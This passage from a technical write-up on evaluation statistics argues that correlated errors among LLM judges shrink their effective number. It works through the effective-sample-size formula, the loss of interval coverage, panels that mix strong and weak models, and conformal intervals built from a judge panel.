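*k*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 people supplied the correct answer. The formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

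Suppose that judges' scores on a 100-point scale have errors with a standard deviation of 10 and the same correlation of 0.39. A developer who treats the judges as independent divides 10 by √*k* to build a 90% interval around their average:

| Judges | Effective number | Stated half-width | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16.4 | 90% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 78% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 21% |

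Adding judges narrows the interval much faster than it improves the accuracy of the average. The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If the developer estimates the error size from the disagreement between the judges, the interval becomes narrower still, because that standard deviation would be only 7.8 instead of 10.

In Kohli's data, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best judge 71.8%. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 for the whole panel left the effective number of judges almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Kohli measured the accuracy of votes, so the coverage in the table is a calculation, not a result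 from that study.

### Do better or more varied judges help?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were less correlated among weaker judges. They made ten judges from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and had them choose the better of two answers. The average error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

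Some of that high correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. If three judges are each marked wrong on 8% of pairs, and half of those marks are due to wrong labels, the correlation is 0.48 even if the judges' real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. However, they report this for the small models, which were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so label mistakes made up a much smaller part of those models' errors.

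One of their comparisons resembles a deep ensemble because its two judges differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The two judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the effective number by only 0.11.

Mixing strong and weak judges raised the effective number of independent judges more. The errors of the strongest models and the small ones had a correlation of just 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A high effective number means that the judges' errors differ, but the judges may still make many errors.

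Ignoring the correlation can also change the result of a comparison between systems. In simulated tests with 100 pairs of answers, treating all ten judges' votes as independent gave a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once.

### Intervals from a panel

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combined conformal intervals from the three judges that Sheng and colleagues had used. The method takes a weighted average of the intervals' endpoints, then widens or narrows the result using another set of human scores. In theory, this guarantees 90% coverage, but in Liu's results the panel's coverage with CHR was only 71–79% on reasoning.

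These results are weak evidence about panels. The single-judge figures are the same as those of Sheng and colleagues, even though Liu describes splitting the data differently. The panel's figures are also close to the averages for the three judges. For one reasoning dataset, the judges' coverage was 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%, which averages 74.1%, and the panel's was 74.0%. If the final correction had worked, average coverage should have been close to 90%.

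A developer could instead average the judges' scores and apply ordinary conformal prediction to the average. The usual guarantee would hold however correlated the judges were, but averaging would narrow the intervals less if their errors were correlated. If the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok were equal in size and had a correlation of 0.56, intervals around their average score would be only about 16% narrower than intervals around one judge's score, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.
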